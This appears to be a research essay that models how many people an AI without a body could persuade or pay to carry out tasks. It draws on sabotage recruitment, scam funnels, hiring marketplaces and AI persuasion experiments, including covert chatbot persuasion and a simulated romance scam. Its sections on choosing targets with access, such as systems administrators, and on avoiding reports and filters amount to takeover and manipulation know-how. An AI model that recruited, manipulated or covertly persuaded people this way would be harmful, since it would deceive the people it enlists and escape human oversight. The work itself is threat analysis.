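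A shortage of handlers may limit the Russia-linked sabotage campaign in Europe more than a shortage of willing recruits does. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* reports that a dance instructor in Russia recruited at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries during 2024. That would be a substantial share of the activity if Fosse 107, a British radio station, is right that Russia-linked arson and serious sabotage in Europe rose from 12 acts in 2023 to 34 in 2024. The Kremlin has denied running such a campaign. An AI that could handle thousands of recruits at once would remove this limit, but it would still need a way to pay them and check their work.

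### Reports and recruits in Ukraine

Ukraine has the only official figures that include people who reported a recruiter. Its security service, the SBU, runs a chatbot for reporting recruitment attempts. The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and more than 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). The increase may reflect more active recruiters, but the SBU had also advertised the chatbot on billboards, on television and in schools.

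The number of recruits is much smaller. According to SBU figures cited in InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026), Russia drew 365 minors into sabotage and terrorism between 2024 and 2026, or 26.4% of everyone it recruited. That implies about 1,380 recruits of all ages, or about 13 reports for each known recruit.

The share of people who agree is probably lower than one in 14, because most people who refuse probably just stop replying and never report the approach. If Ukrainians reported approaches at the 4.8% rate estimated earlier for American fraud victims, 18,000 reports would mean 375,000 approaches, and the known recruits would be 0.4% of the people approached. Ukrainians probably report more readily than that in wartime, which would raise the share, as would any recruits the SBU hasn't discovered. The totals for reports and known recruits also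 cover somewhat different periods. These figures therefore support only a rough range of 0.4% to 7% for the share of people recruited after a first contact, which combines the first reply with later stages.

The reports have not stopped the sabotage. In *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, the same service, under its English initials SSU, says it recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism during part of 2026. The authorities prevented 84 and solved 249. About 72% of the plots went ahead if the 84 are among the 300, or about 78% if they are additional. Both figures are close to the 81% in the European list and have the same weakness.

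A campaign can therefore continue despite thousands of reports, although a single early report might end one in the scenario described at the start. Russia's handlers can keep operating after being reported because most are out of reach of the Ukrainian police. An AI would be more vulnerable if its servers were in a country that wanted to stop it. In Ternopil, one student's report was enough to prevent a crime and identify the handler.

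The authorities solved roughly five in six of the recorded cases, and by April 2025 they had detained more than 600 people in a year and a half. Prosecutors have charged only 45 minors, and courts have convicted 23 of them. The other 320 or so did not necessarily escape, because the prosecutors' count starts in 2022 and the SBU's in 2024, the two bodies may define recruitment differently, and children under 14 cannot be charged.

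Some recruits died carrying out their tasks. In March 2025, two teenagers were carrying a bomb near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk when their handlers set it off remotely, killing the 15-year-old and maiming the 17-year-old. Others did not know whom they were working for. LB.ua quotes an SBU adviser on a retired soldier who thought he was working for Ukraine and could not believe otherwise when officers detained him.

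High arrest rates reduce sustained compliance much more than they reduce the completion of any one task. An arrest the day after a single fire matters little to a handler who wanted only that fire, but it matters a great deal if the plan needs the same person for six months.

### Clicks on money-mule advertisements

Money mules let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts. This takes no skill, and nearly every adult has a bank account, so hardly anyone would drop out at the capability stage.

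Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022), in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, measured how many people respond to an offer of this kind. They placed advertisements on Instagram that invited Dutch users aged 18 to 25 to earn money with their bank card. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign. The researchers ran it twice, for 19 days each time, with different instructions to Instagram's advertising system:

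| Campaign | People reached | Average views per person | People who clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the widest audience | 55,160 | 1.0 | 136 | 0.25% |
| Aimed at the most clicks | 37,803 | 4.3 | 770 | 2.04% |

The second campaign's rate is about eight times the first. Repetition could account for a factor of about four, because people saw the advertisement about four times as often. The remaining factor of two probably reflects Instagram's choice of audience, since its software learns which users tend to click and shows them the advertisement. But repeated views rarely raise the rate in full proportion, so the software may account for more than a factor of two.

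Bekkers and colleagues conclude that about 1% of young users are interested in earning money this way. The clicks are weak evidence for that, because some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to find out whether the offer was a scam. The experiment ended at the click, which is a first reply, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell who would have handed over account details.

The two campaigns cost €6,268, or about €7 for each person who clicked, which counts here as a first reply. At that price, a million first replies would cost about €7 million, but an advertiser would run out of interested young Dutch people well before getting that many.

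A mule may also be useful only briefly, because someone whose bank accounts are blocked can't do the job again. VU Amsterdam quotes Bekkers's warning that lending an account even once can lead to blocked accounts and a criminal record.

### Errands for AI agents

On RentAHuman, anyone can post a paid task, called a bounty, through the website or through software that an AI agent can operate. In December 2026, the site advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles, but its home page did not show how many tasks had been completed.

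Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public bounty on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. At that time the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The records show:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bounties | 303 |
| Places for workers | 12,049 |
| Views | 568,948 |
| Applications | about 30,000 |
| Places filled | about 100 to 295 |

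The last two rows are uncertain because the study's figures are inconsistent. The study reports both 50,953 and 29,953 applications, but only the lower total matches its breakdown by type of account. It also reports 295 filled places, which would be 2.4% of those on offer, but gives the fill rate as 0.8%, which implies about 100 filled places. Whichever figures are correct, at most 1 application in 100 led to a filled place.

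These losses occurred mostly because requesters didn't choose anyone, even though there were more than two applications for every place. The British Army similarly turns away applicants when it is full. Workers themselves dropped out earlier, between registering and applying. Even if nobody applied twice, fewer than 6% of those registered had applied for any of these jobs, which suggests that most people registered out of curiosity rather than because they were ready to work.

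The number of filled places may also undercount completed work. Of 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 had no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters sometimes collect the work with the application and never pay. One of the two researchers applied for a bounty to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid. That was a single trial, and there are more ordinary explanations. At least some requesters dealt with workers outside the site, and others may have closed bounties they no longer needed.

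More than 90% of these early bounties could be done remotely, and many asked for things like following an account on social media. By the end of May, a larger share of the work was physical. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 779 asked for work (the rest were advertisements and other posts), and 378 of the 779 (48.5%) required someone to act in the physical world. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779, though a cancelled listing isn't necessarily a failed task. The public records do not show who accepted, finished or was paid for any of the tasks.

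It is also unclear how many of the requesters were AI agents. Of the May listings, 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and 75% of these asked for physical action, compared with 45% of those from accounts labelled human. However, the 72 came from only 20 account names, and the labels are unreliable. In February, 99 bounties had arrived through channels meant for software, yet the site labelled all their posters as human. People can use those channels too, but some of the accounts posted a new bounty about every 30 seconds, which few people would do by hand.

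One such account asked for an item to be delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another group of bounties was for telephoning a public library and sending the answers to a web address that software could read. An AI without a body would need errands like these. Neither study establishes whether anyone carried them out.

### What payment can replace

Paying someone to do an ordinary errand makes most stages of persuasion unnecessary. The median bounty in February offered $25 per worker and attracted 29 applications. A requester who wants one parcel delivered can choose from a few dozen applicants instead of leading a million people through weeks of increasingly large requests. The worker doesn't have to trust the requester for long, believe in a cause or know that the requester is a machine.

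People also commit crimes for pay. ICCT found that money motivated nearly all of the perpetrators it identified, including most of those who sympathised with Russia. People who travelled to another country for an attack typically received only a few hundred euros. In Ukraine, the same work can bring a life sentence. An AI with money would therefore have little need for devoted followers just to get someone to set a fire or take a photograph.

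This strongly supports the argument from rare compliance, but only for tasks of that kind. Some recruits were paid little partly because their work was simple. According to ICCT, committed supporters often received several thousand euros, arguably because they were prepared to attempt more difficult attacks. None of the cases involved a stranger recruited online running a laboratory or keeping a room full of computers working for a year.

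Employers also have to check that the work was done. An AI that pays for a delivery has to confirm that the parcel arrived, and a worker who is paid on the basis of a photograph has some incentive to fake it. In the May listings, 37% of requesters wanted photos, 27% wanted video and 31% wanted proof of the worker's identity. The saboteurs' handlers had the same problem, and after the attacks in Lithuania the network sent another man to inspect the damage. Each check adds a task, and sometimes another person who could fail or talk to the police.

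Open marketplaces also make some abusive requests easy to detect. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple text filters that together caught every bounty they had judged abusive, with one false alarm among 303. They wrote the filters after reading the bounties, so the filters would do worse on new ones, especially if posters tried to evade detection. No filter would flag a request to collect a package, whatever the package was for.

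### A value for the last stage

The available counts leave out different parts of the funnel. The European row uses the earlier list because only that list separates completed attacks from foiled ones.

| Case | People reached | First replies | Agreed or hired | Tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in Europe | Unknown | Unknown | 131 known perpetrators | 89 of 110 known plots |
| Sabotage in Ukraine | Unknown | Unknown | About 1,380 known recruits | 72% to 78% of recorded plots in part of 2026 |
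| Money-mule advertisements | 92,963 | 906 clicks | Not measured | Not measured |
| RentAHuman, February 2026 | 568,948 views | About 30,000 applications | About 100 to 295 places filled | Unknown |

Only the sabotage cases provide a figure similar to p₄, and they count plots rather than people. The 72% to 81% of plots that went ahead is best treated as an upper limit for simple tasks, because it leaves out recruits who backed out unnoticed and includes attacks that failed to do what the handler wanted. But p₄ applies only to people capable of the task, and some of these recruits plainly were not, which is a reason not to set p₄ too far below the observed range.

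About 50% is a reasonable working value for a simple task, with a range of 30% to 80%, and it happens to match the toy case. The true rate could be higher for lawful errands, because nobody is trying to stop the worker, but RentAHuman's public records are not enough to confirm this. For skilled work that lasts for months, 50% is probably too optimistic unless the AI hires professionals, who have done the job before and have a reputation to protect.

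## Can better persuasion or better selection raise the yield?

Nearly all the stage rates so far come from people persuading other people. An AI could improve on them by being more persuasive or by choosing more carefully whom it approaches. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments, but most of what is known about selection comes from a theoretical model and from the practices of scammers and spies.

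### Debaters, fundraisers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

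The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Every human group did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

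The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Their main disadvantage seems to have been speed. They wrote about 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, whereas the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as a human stranger has to write like one, so it may have to give up much of this advantage.

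In the fourth experiment, participants discussed Save the Children with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was only 14.7 pence per person.

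The effect on the number of donors was much smaller than a factor of three. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. These differences are consistent with the observed gap of about 15 pence per person only if most people gave to the canvassers too. Suppose 75% of the canvassers' partners gave an average of 73 pence. The AI's figures would then be 81% and 86 pence, which produces that gap. If only 40% had given to the canvassers, the gap could not have exceeded about 11 pence. The AI therefore probably increased the number of donors by less than a tenth, and most of its advantage came from larger gifts. A charity may not care whether extra money comes from more donors or larger gifts, but someone who needs a helper with a van still lacks one if other people each give a little more.

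The effects also faded. About four and a half months later the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI's conversation nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what people donated. The AI's effect on opinions was still detectable after a median of ten months, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that good human persuaders already work near the limit. They are a weaker test of the prediction that AI will not outperform trained people at getting others to act against their own interest, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is barely a sacrifice.

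Signing a petition is another small act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 participants, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The increase came mostly from people who already supported the cause. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so the 13-point shift in the policy experiments is a poor guide to what people will do.

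Extra signatures also help little if the aim is a larger commitment. In the charity data discussed earlier, only 0.34% of petition signers gave money when asked right after signing. At that rate, a thousand of these AI conversations would produce 197 more signatures and less than one more donation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation, and the AI could choose its subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an AI that had to wait for an opening. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

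- One group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opportunity.
- Another group used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. A more sensitive three-question scale did show a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

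Much of the difference arose because the chatbot seldom made the covert argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money, paid participants for at least ten conversations a week, and added two features midway to steer them towards economics. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

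More exposure didn't obviously help. The third of users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap between the covert and open effects, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes and the covert effect often days or weeks later. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as causal, since it depends on what people chose to talk about.

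Users with the covert version also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, both by 0.1 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. They did not use it detectably less during the study, but they were being paid.

This experiment is the closest to the scenario in which a busy politician's trusted AI slips in one false claim about an adviser. It suggests that passing remarks from a familiar assistant change little. But it is a fairly weak test because, unlike a comment about basic income, a report that a colleague is disloyal calls for a decision.

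The more important result for the funnel is that so few conversations gave the chatbot a chance. An AI could raise the subject more often or ask openly. The 21-point result suggests that asking openly works far better, but open requests are also much easier for users, auditors and journalists to spot.

### A week of messages from a supposed friend

In the romance-scam simulation by Gressel and colleagues, the AI had time to build a relationship before it asked for anything. Of the 36 volunteers recruited from a university community, four took part in a pilot and 32 enrolled in the main study, where 10 withdrew and 22 finished. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both to be people. The human partners were from the same university and had six hours of training. The AI split its messages into short bursts,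 made small typing errors, and paused before it answered.

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, which are the 46% and 18% reported earlier. The AI also scored higher on trust and received 70% to 80% of all participants' messages. One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive". The AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are old by late 2026 standards, so a current model might do better still.

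The 46% excludes the 10 people who withdrew. The researchers say they left because they lacked time or interest. People leave real funnels for the same reasons. Counting them as refusals lowers the rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. The AI's rate is still two and a half times the human's, because both rates now include the same 10 people.

With so few participants, the strength of the evidence for that ratio depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The apps also differed in kind. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some participants may have had more use for.

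Even if the 46% figure were reliable, it would not apply to a more demanding request. The app was free, took a minute to install and could be deleted just as quickly. The volunteers had received a modest payment to take part in a university study, so they had good reason to think it would not harm them, and some may have seen the request as one more task. In the spam experiment, visitors were about 31 times as likely to run a free program as to try to buy something. If a request for money reduced compliance by as much here, 46% would become about 1.5%. The two settings are too different for that to be an estimate, but it illustrates how much compliance can depend on what is requested.

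People who run real romance scams seem to distinguish between the stages too. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. But across all 145 interviews, insiders said senior staff handled the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. These interviews are evidence of what experienced criminals trusted AI to do at the time, and they may have been too cautious.

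### Small requests before large ones

A persuader could also try to raise the rate at each stage by asking for something small first. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, after a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. In the experiment, the large request was to let a team of men into one's home for two hours to list the household products. According to the summary in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), 52.8% of people who had already done a small favour agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had agreed to the favour but not carried it out, and 22.2% of those who received only the large request.

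Asking for a small favour first can raise the rate at the second step without producing more people at the end, because some refuse the favour. If the persuader gives up on those people, asking for the favour first beats a direct request only when more than 42% of people do the favour (22.2 ÷ 52.8). Online appeals fall far short of that, and the nonprofits' petition emails discussed earlier lead to only about a tenth as many gifts as emails that ask for money directly.

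The reverse order, making an excessive request and then retreating to a moderate one, has a modest effect. The *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) combined 89 comparisons of what people agreed to do and 53 of what they did, and found correlations of 0.14 for agreement and 0.08 for behaviour. Where about half of people comply, those correspond to increases of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points. The effect on behaviour was larger for requests for money than for requests to volunteer, so it may be even smaller for the kind of help an AI without a body would need.

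The petition experiments included an AI version of the small-to-large sequence. One of the eight strategies instructed the model to lead people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge. It raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, the third-highest result, but the differences between strategies were small, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The sequence also consisted of verbal commitments within a single conversation of about seven minutes, whereas the call-centre customer sends $250 and then $2,500. None of these experiments had an AI make increasingly large requests over weeks.

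### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

Persuasion takes effort, and effort spent on someone who will never comply is wasted. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a model of this problem. A viable target is someone who will yield a profit if the scammer pursues them. A false positive is someone the scammer pursues who turns out to yield nothing. Three quantities determine what the scammer should do:

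- d, the share of the population that is viable
- G, the net gain from pursuing a viable target
- C, the cost of pursuing a target who yields nothing

Suppose a fraction d of people are viable, each viable person brings a gain G, and each failure has a cost C. Pursuing everybody then gains an average of dG per person and wastes (1 − d)C, so it is worthwhile only if dG > (1 − d)C, or d > C/(G + C). If 1% of people are viable, the gain from each must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

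When pursuing everybody is unprofitable, the scammer has to choose targets by imperfect signs, such as a person's job or the tone of a reply. Stricter selection avoids more false positives but misses more viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost. If one person in ten is viable, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the viable targets. If one in a hundred is viable, that share falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in the number of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24. At very low densities, the same tenfold drop can reduce it by a factor of a thousand or more.

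This could explain why 51% of the emails in one online collection of scams offering a share of a fortune mentioned Nigeria, a country that many readers associate with this fraud. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but corresponding with each person who answers takes hours. An absurd story puts off most of the people who would answer a believable one, become suspicious after a week and quit. Those who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

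The following numbers are invented to show the effect. A million people receive an email, and each victim eventually pays $2,000.

| | Plausible opening | Implausible opening |
|---|---|---|
| First replies | 10,000 | 200 |
| Victims | 80 | 40 |
| Victims per million first replies | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to pursue | −$40,000 | $76,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs 10 cents | $159,000 | about $80,000 |

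The implausible opening raises the yield 25-fold but halves the number of victims. A high yield may therefore simply mean that people dropped out before the count began. The same effect may explain part of army recruiting's high rate, because most people who would hate military life never enquire.

The last two rows show why cheap conversation matters. At $20 per reply the scammer needs the filter, but at 10 cents the plausible opening earns twice as much. Herley notes that when pursuing a target costs nothing, an attack is profitable if there are any viable targets. An AI that can chat for almost nothing is close to that case, so it could tolerate far more people losing interest. But an AI with something to hide still risks being reported by anyone who becomes suspicious.

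The model's explanation of the emails remains unproven. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may copy a familiar format because they lack the means to do better, while a small number of more believable emails may make most of the money. The scam compounds do support the broader point, since their workers drop sceptical targets early, but the workers do this during the conversation rather than through an absurd opening.

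Selection also takes many examples of the people being sought, and rare targets supply few. A chatbot with months of a user's conversations would know much more about that person's job, finances and friendships than an email scammer does, but it would still have to learn which details predict that someone will agree to an unusual request. The software that chose the audience for the Dutch money-mule advertisements had hundreds of clicks to learn from and perhaps doubled the click rate.

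### Starting with people who have access

Access is easier to identify than willingness, because many people publish their job title. Foreign intelligence services already use this information. According to a UK government news story, the domestic security service MI5 has seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reports that those approached include staff in virtually every government department and in key industries. The spies' offers include speaking engagements, business and travel.

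In June 2026, the security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly warned of a method in which the targets come forward themselves. According to the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, people working for Chinese military intelligence pose as consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms, advertise for defence and foreign-policy analysts, and then press successful candidates for information that isn't public. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* puts the number of advertisements in the thousands. Recruiters can learn about an applicant's access from the CV before any conversation begins, and applying already shows some interest in paid work.

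BBC News adds that a large number of the people approached are thought to have engaged at first. This is good evidence that people with access reply to strangers, but it doesn't show how many hand anything over, because 10,000 is the number of approaches and engaging is only a first reply. MI5 also cannot count approaches that nobody noticed.

About one American job in 500 belongs to a systems administrator, so contacting only administrators could raise p₃ from 0.2% to nearly 100% for a task that any administrator could do. Even if warnings and the fear of losing a good job cut their compliance to between a seventh and a quarter of the usual rate, as suggested earlier, the yield would still be about 70 to 125 times higher. None of the persuasion experiments shows an improvement nearly that large.

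But this kind of selection also shrinks the audience. At the company with four administrators mentioned earlier, if each has a 1% chance of complying, there is only a 4% chance that at least one will, and each one who refuses can warn the other three. Selection therefore helps most when any of many targets would be acceptable, as for a spy who would take secrets from any ministry.

### Which stages AI has improved

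The experiments cover the early stages much better than the later ones:

| Stage | Evidence on AI | Improvement over people |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Participants had agreed to take part | Untested |
| First costly step | £1 donations, a free app | Shown for very small costs |
| Sustained compliance | No detectable effect on a second donation months later | Not shown |
| Capability | Persuasion cannot supply it, but selection can find it | AI selection untested |
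| Useful action | No experiment measured a completed job | Untested |

The AI increased the number of donors by less than a tenth and app installations by a factor of about 2.5. Multiplying the working value for p₁ by 1.1 to 2.5 would raise it from 5% to between 5.5% and 12.5%. The upper figure is generous because it assumes an advantage measured with a free app would carry over to requests for money or hours of work. Even so, it is well inside the range of 0.3% to 40% that is consistent with the human evidence.

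There is no comparable basis for raising p₂ above 10%. An AI can keep writing to people without tiring, which may well help, but the week-long simulation ended with its first request, so it did not test the effect of further messages.

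## What number is left when all the stages are multiplied?

Four stages separate a first reply from a useful action, and the evidence supports at least a rough range for each of them. Take a task that one continuing complier in a hundred could do. Suppose that 7% of repliers take a costly step, as in the leaked call-centre files, that 10% of those keep complying, and that a fifth of the capable people finish the job:

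1,000,000 × 7% × 10% × 1% × 20% = 14

Of a million people who send a first reply, 70,000 take a demanding step, 7,000 continue, and 70 are capable, producing 14 useful actions. But the last two rates are arbitrary here, and both depend so heavily on the task that a single figure for all tasks would mean little.

### An easy task and a hard one

Anyone with a free afternoon can do the easy task, such as telephoning a library and writing down the answers. The hard task is to restore deleted files at any one American hospital, which takes a scarce skill and access to the hospital's systems. About 1 American job in 500 belongs to a systems administrator. If 1 administrator in 20 works at a hospital, which is a guess, then 1 complier in 10,000 could do the hard task.

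| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First costly step (p₁) | 0.3% | 5% | 40% | Low: a click, then an open request for money. Middle: judgement, near the call centres' 7%. High: conversations with scammers |
| Sustained compliance (p₂) | 2% | 10% | 60% | Low: guess. Middle: judgement from repeat payments to fraudsters. High: mail-fraud victims who paid again |
| Capability (p₃), easy task | 20% | 50% | 90% | Guesses |
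| Capability (p₃), hard task | 0.0015% | 0.01% | 0.03% | Middle: job counts and a guess. Low: administrators comply a seventh as often as others. High: three times as often (a guess) |
| Useful action (p₄), easy task | 30% | 50% | 80% | Sabotage plots that went ahead, adjusted by judgement |
| Useful action (p₄), hard task | 5% | 20% | 50% | Guesses |

Multiplying each column gives the number of useful actions per million first replies:

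| Task | All low | All middle | All high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6 | 1,250 | 172,800 |
| Hard | 0.000045 | 0.1 | 36 |

At the middle rates, a million replies are far more than the easy task requires, but the hard task takes ten million replies for each expected success. The Dutch money-mule advertisements cost roughly €7 per click. At that price, ten million replies would cost €70 million, several hundred times an administrator's yearly salary. A chatbot that already has a large audience might get replies for much less.

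### Which stage moves the result most

The next table changes one rate at a time and leaves the other three at their middle values.

| Rate that changes | Easy task, low to high | Hard task, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| First costly step | 75 to 10,000 | 0.006 to 0.8 |
| Sustained compliance | 250 to 7,500 | 0.02 to 0.6 |
| Capability | 500 to 2,250 | 0.015 to 0.3 |
| Useful action | 750 to 2,000 | 0.025 to 0.25 |

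For either task, the first demanding step adds the most uncertainty to the final number. Its high value is about 133 times its low value, compared with 30 times for sustained compliance. Much of that range comes from combining different situations. Someone who knew that an approach would begin with a click, or with a long conversation, could use a far narrower range.

The middle result is 12,500 times smaller for the hard task than for the easy one, and capability, the largest contributor, accounts for a factor of 5,000 of that. None of the table's uncertainties about persuasion is nearly as large. Even if a million people replied and all of them took a demanding step and kept complying, only 100 would be able to restore a hospital's files, and about 20 of those would succeed.

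### Rates that come from different people

The formula is exact only when each rate describes people who have passed all the earlier stages. The middle column doesn't meet that condition because its successive rates come from customers of European call centres, American mail-fraud victims, the American workforce and saboteurs.

The mail-fraud records offer a rare chance to see how wrong a borrowed rate can be. RTI International's *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention Study*, the full report on those records, gives the share of victims who paid once, twice, three times and so on. From these one can work out how many went on to pay again:

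| Payments already made | Share who paid again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 84% |

An analyst who knew only the first rate, 62%, and assumed that it applied after every payment would expect about 100 of the 1.38 million victims to pay more than 20 times, but about 122,000 did. The estimate is so low because a victim who pays more than 20 times has to continue after each of the first 20 payments, and 62% raised to the 20th power is 0.007%.

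The rate rises because the people least inclined to continue drop out at each payment, and perhaps also because paying becomes a habit. In a later experiment, RTI International watched for new payments from people whose envelopes the postal inspectors had intercepted. About 7% of those known to have paid only once responded to another mailing within roughly four months, compared with 29% of those known to have paid several times. The difference fits both explanations equally well.

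Sorting also changes who is left for the capability stage. The National Institute of Justice reports that victims aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely to pay again than victims in their fifties, while those in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely. When RTI International surveyed the people in its experiment, most of whom had paid repeatedly for years, nearly two-thirds of those who answered were over 70. The true share may be lower, since older people answer more postal surveys. Still, fewer people than average in such a group would be able to carry computers up a flight of stairs. More might well be able to pay for them, since victims in poor neighbourhoods were less likely to pay repeatedly.

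Another common error is to count one loss twice. The call centres had already screened out people without enough money, so multiplying their 7% by the 38% of Americans with $5,000 in savings could make the answer up to 2.6 times too low. The 7% also includes losses that another operation might not have. According to Qurium, agents refused blurry pictures of identity papers and customers often had to start again, so some presumably gave up.

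Sustained compliance and useful action overlap in a similar way. The 10% for sustained compliance already excludes people who stop doing what they are asked, and the 50% for completing a simple task allows for recruits who back out. A volunteer who accepts a job and never turns up can therefore be subtracted twice, which probably makes the 1,250 for the easy task a little too low.

### Why the extremes are too extreme

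The results for the hard task range from 0.000045 to 36, a factor of 800,000. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the endpoints require all four rates to be at their worst or all four to be at their best.

Multiplying the four low values gives a far more cautious estimate than any one of them. Suppose the true rate at each stage has a 5% chance of being below its low value, and the stages are independent. The chance that all four rates are below their low values is then 1 in 160,000. The product of the true rates could also fall below the product of the low values if, for instance, one rate were extremely low and the rest were ordinary. If the four rates are equally uncertain, with bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, the total chance of the product falling that low is about 1 in 2,000.

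*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect in risk estimates, where analysts often choose a high value for every input to be safe. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* applies the idea to polluted U.S. sites. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted no more than 5% to 10% of exposed people to face a cancer risk above its goal. The paper argues that the agency's guidance distorted this aim by prescribing unsuitable methods and exposure factors.

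A better method is to give each rate a spread and combine the spreads. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Suppose that our uncertainty about each rate is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true rate is within a factor of three of the middle value. Multiplying rates means adding their logarithms, and when independent quantities are added, their squared standard deviations add too:

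√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1

The product has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. It would be two if the four errors always went in the same direction, as they might if all four guesses relied on the same mistaken belief about human nature.

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude describes the hard task well. If each stage in the first table has a 5% chance of falling below its low value and a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the combined standard deviation is 0.93 orders. There is then roughly a 90% chance that the expected number of successes per million replies is between 0.002 and 4.4, a factor of about 2,000.

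An average behaves oddly with such a spread. If the rates turn out ten times better than the middle estimate, the hard task's result rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9. If they turn out ten times worse, it falls to 0.01, a loss of only 0.09. The possible gains therefore outweigh the possible losses, and the mean is higher than the median, the value with equal chances on either side. For a lognormal quantity with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is about 14 times the median:

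mean ÷ median = e^((ln 10)² ÷ 2) ≈ 14

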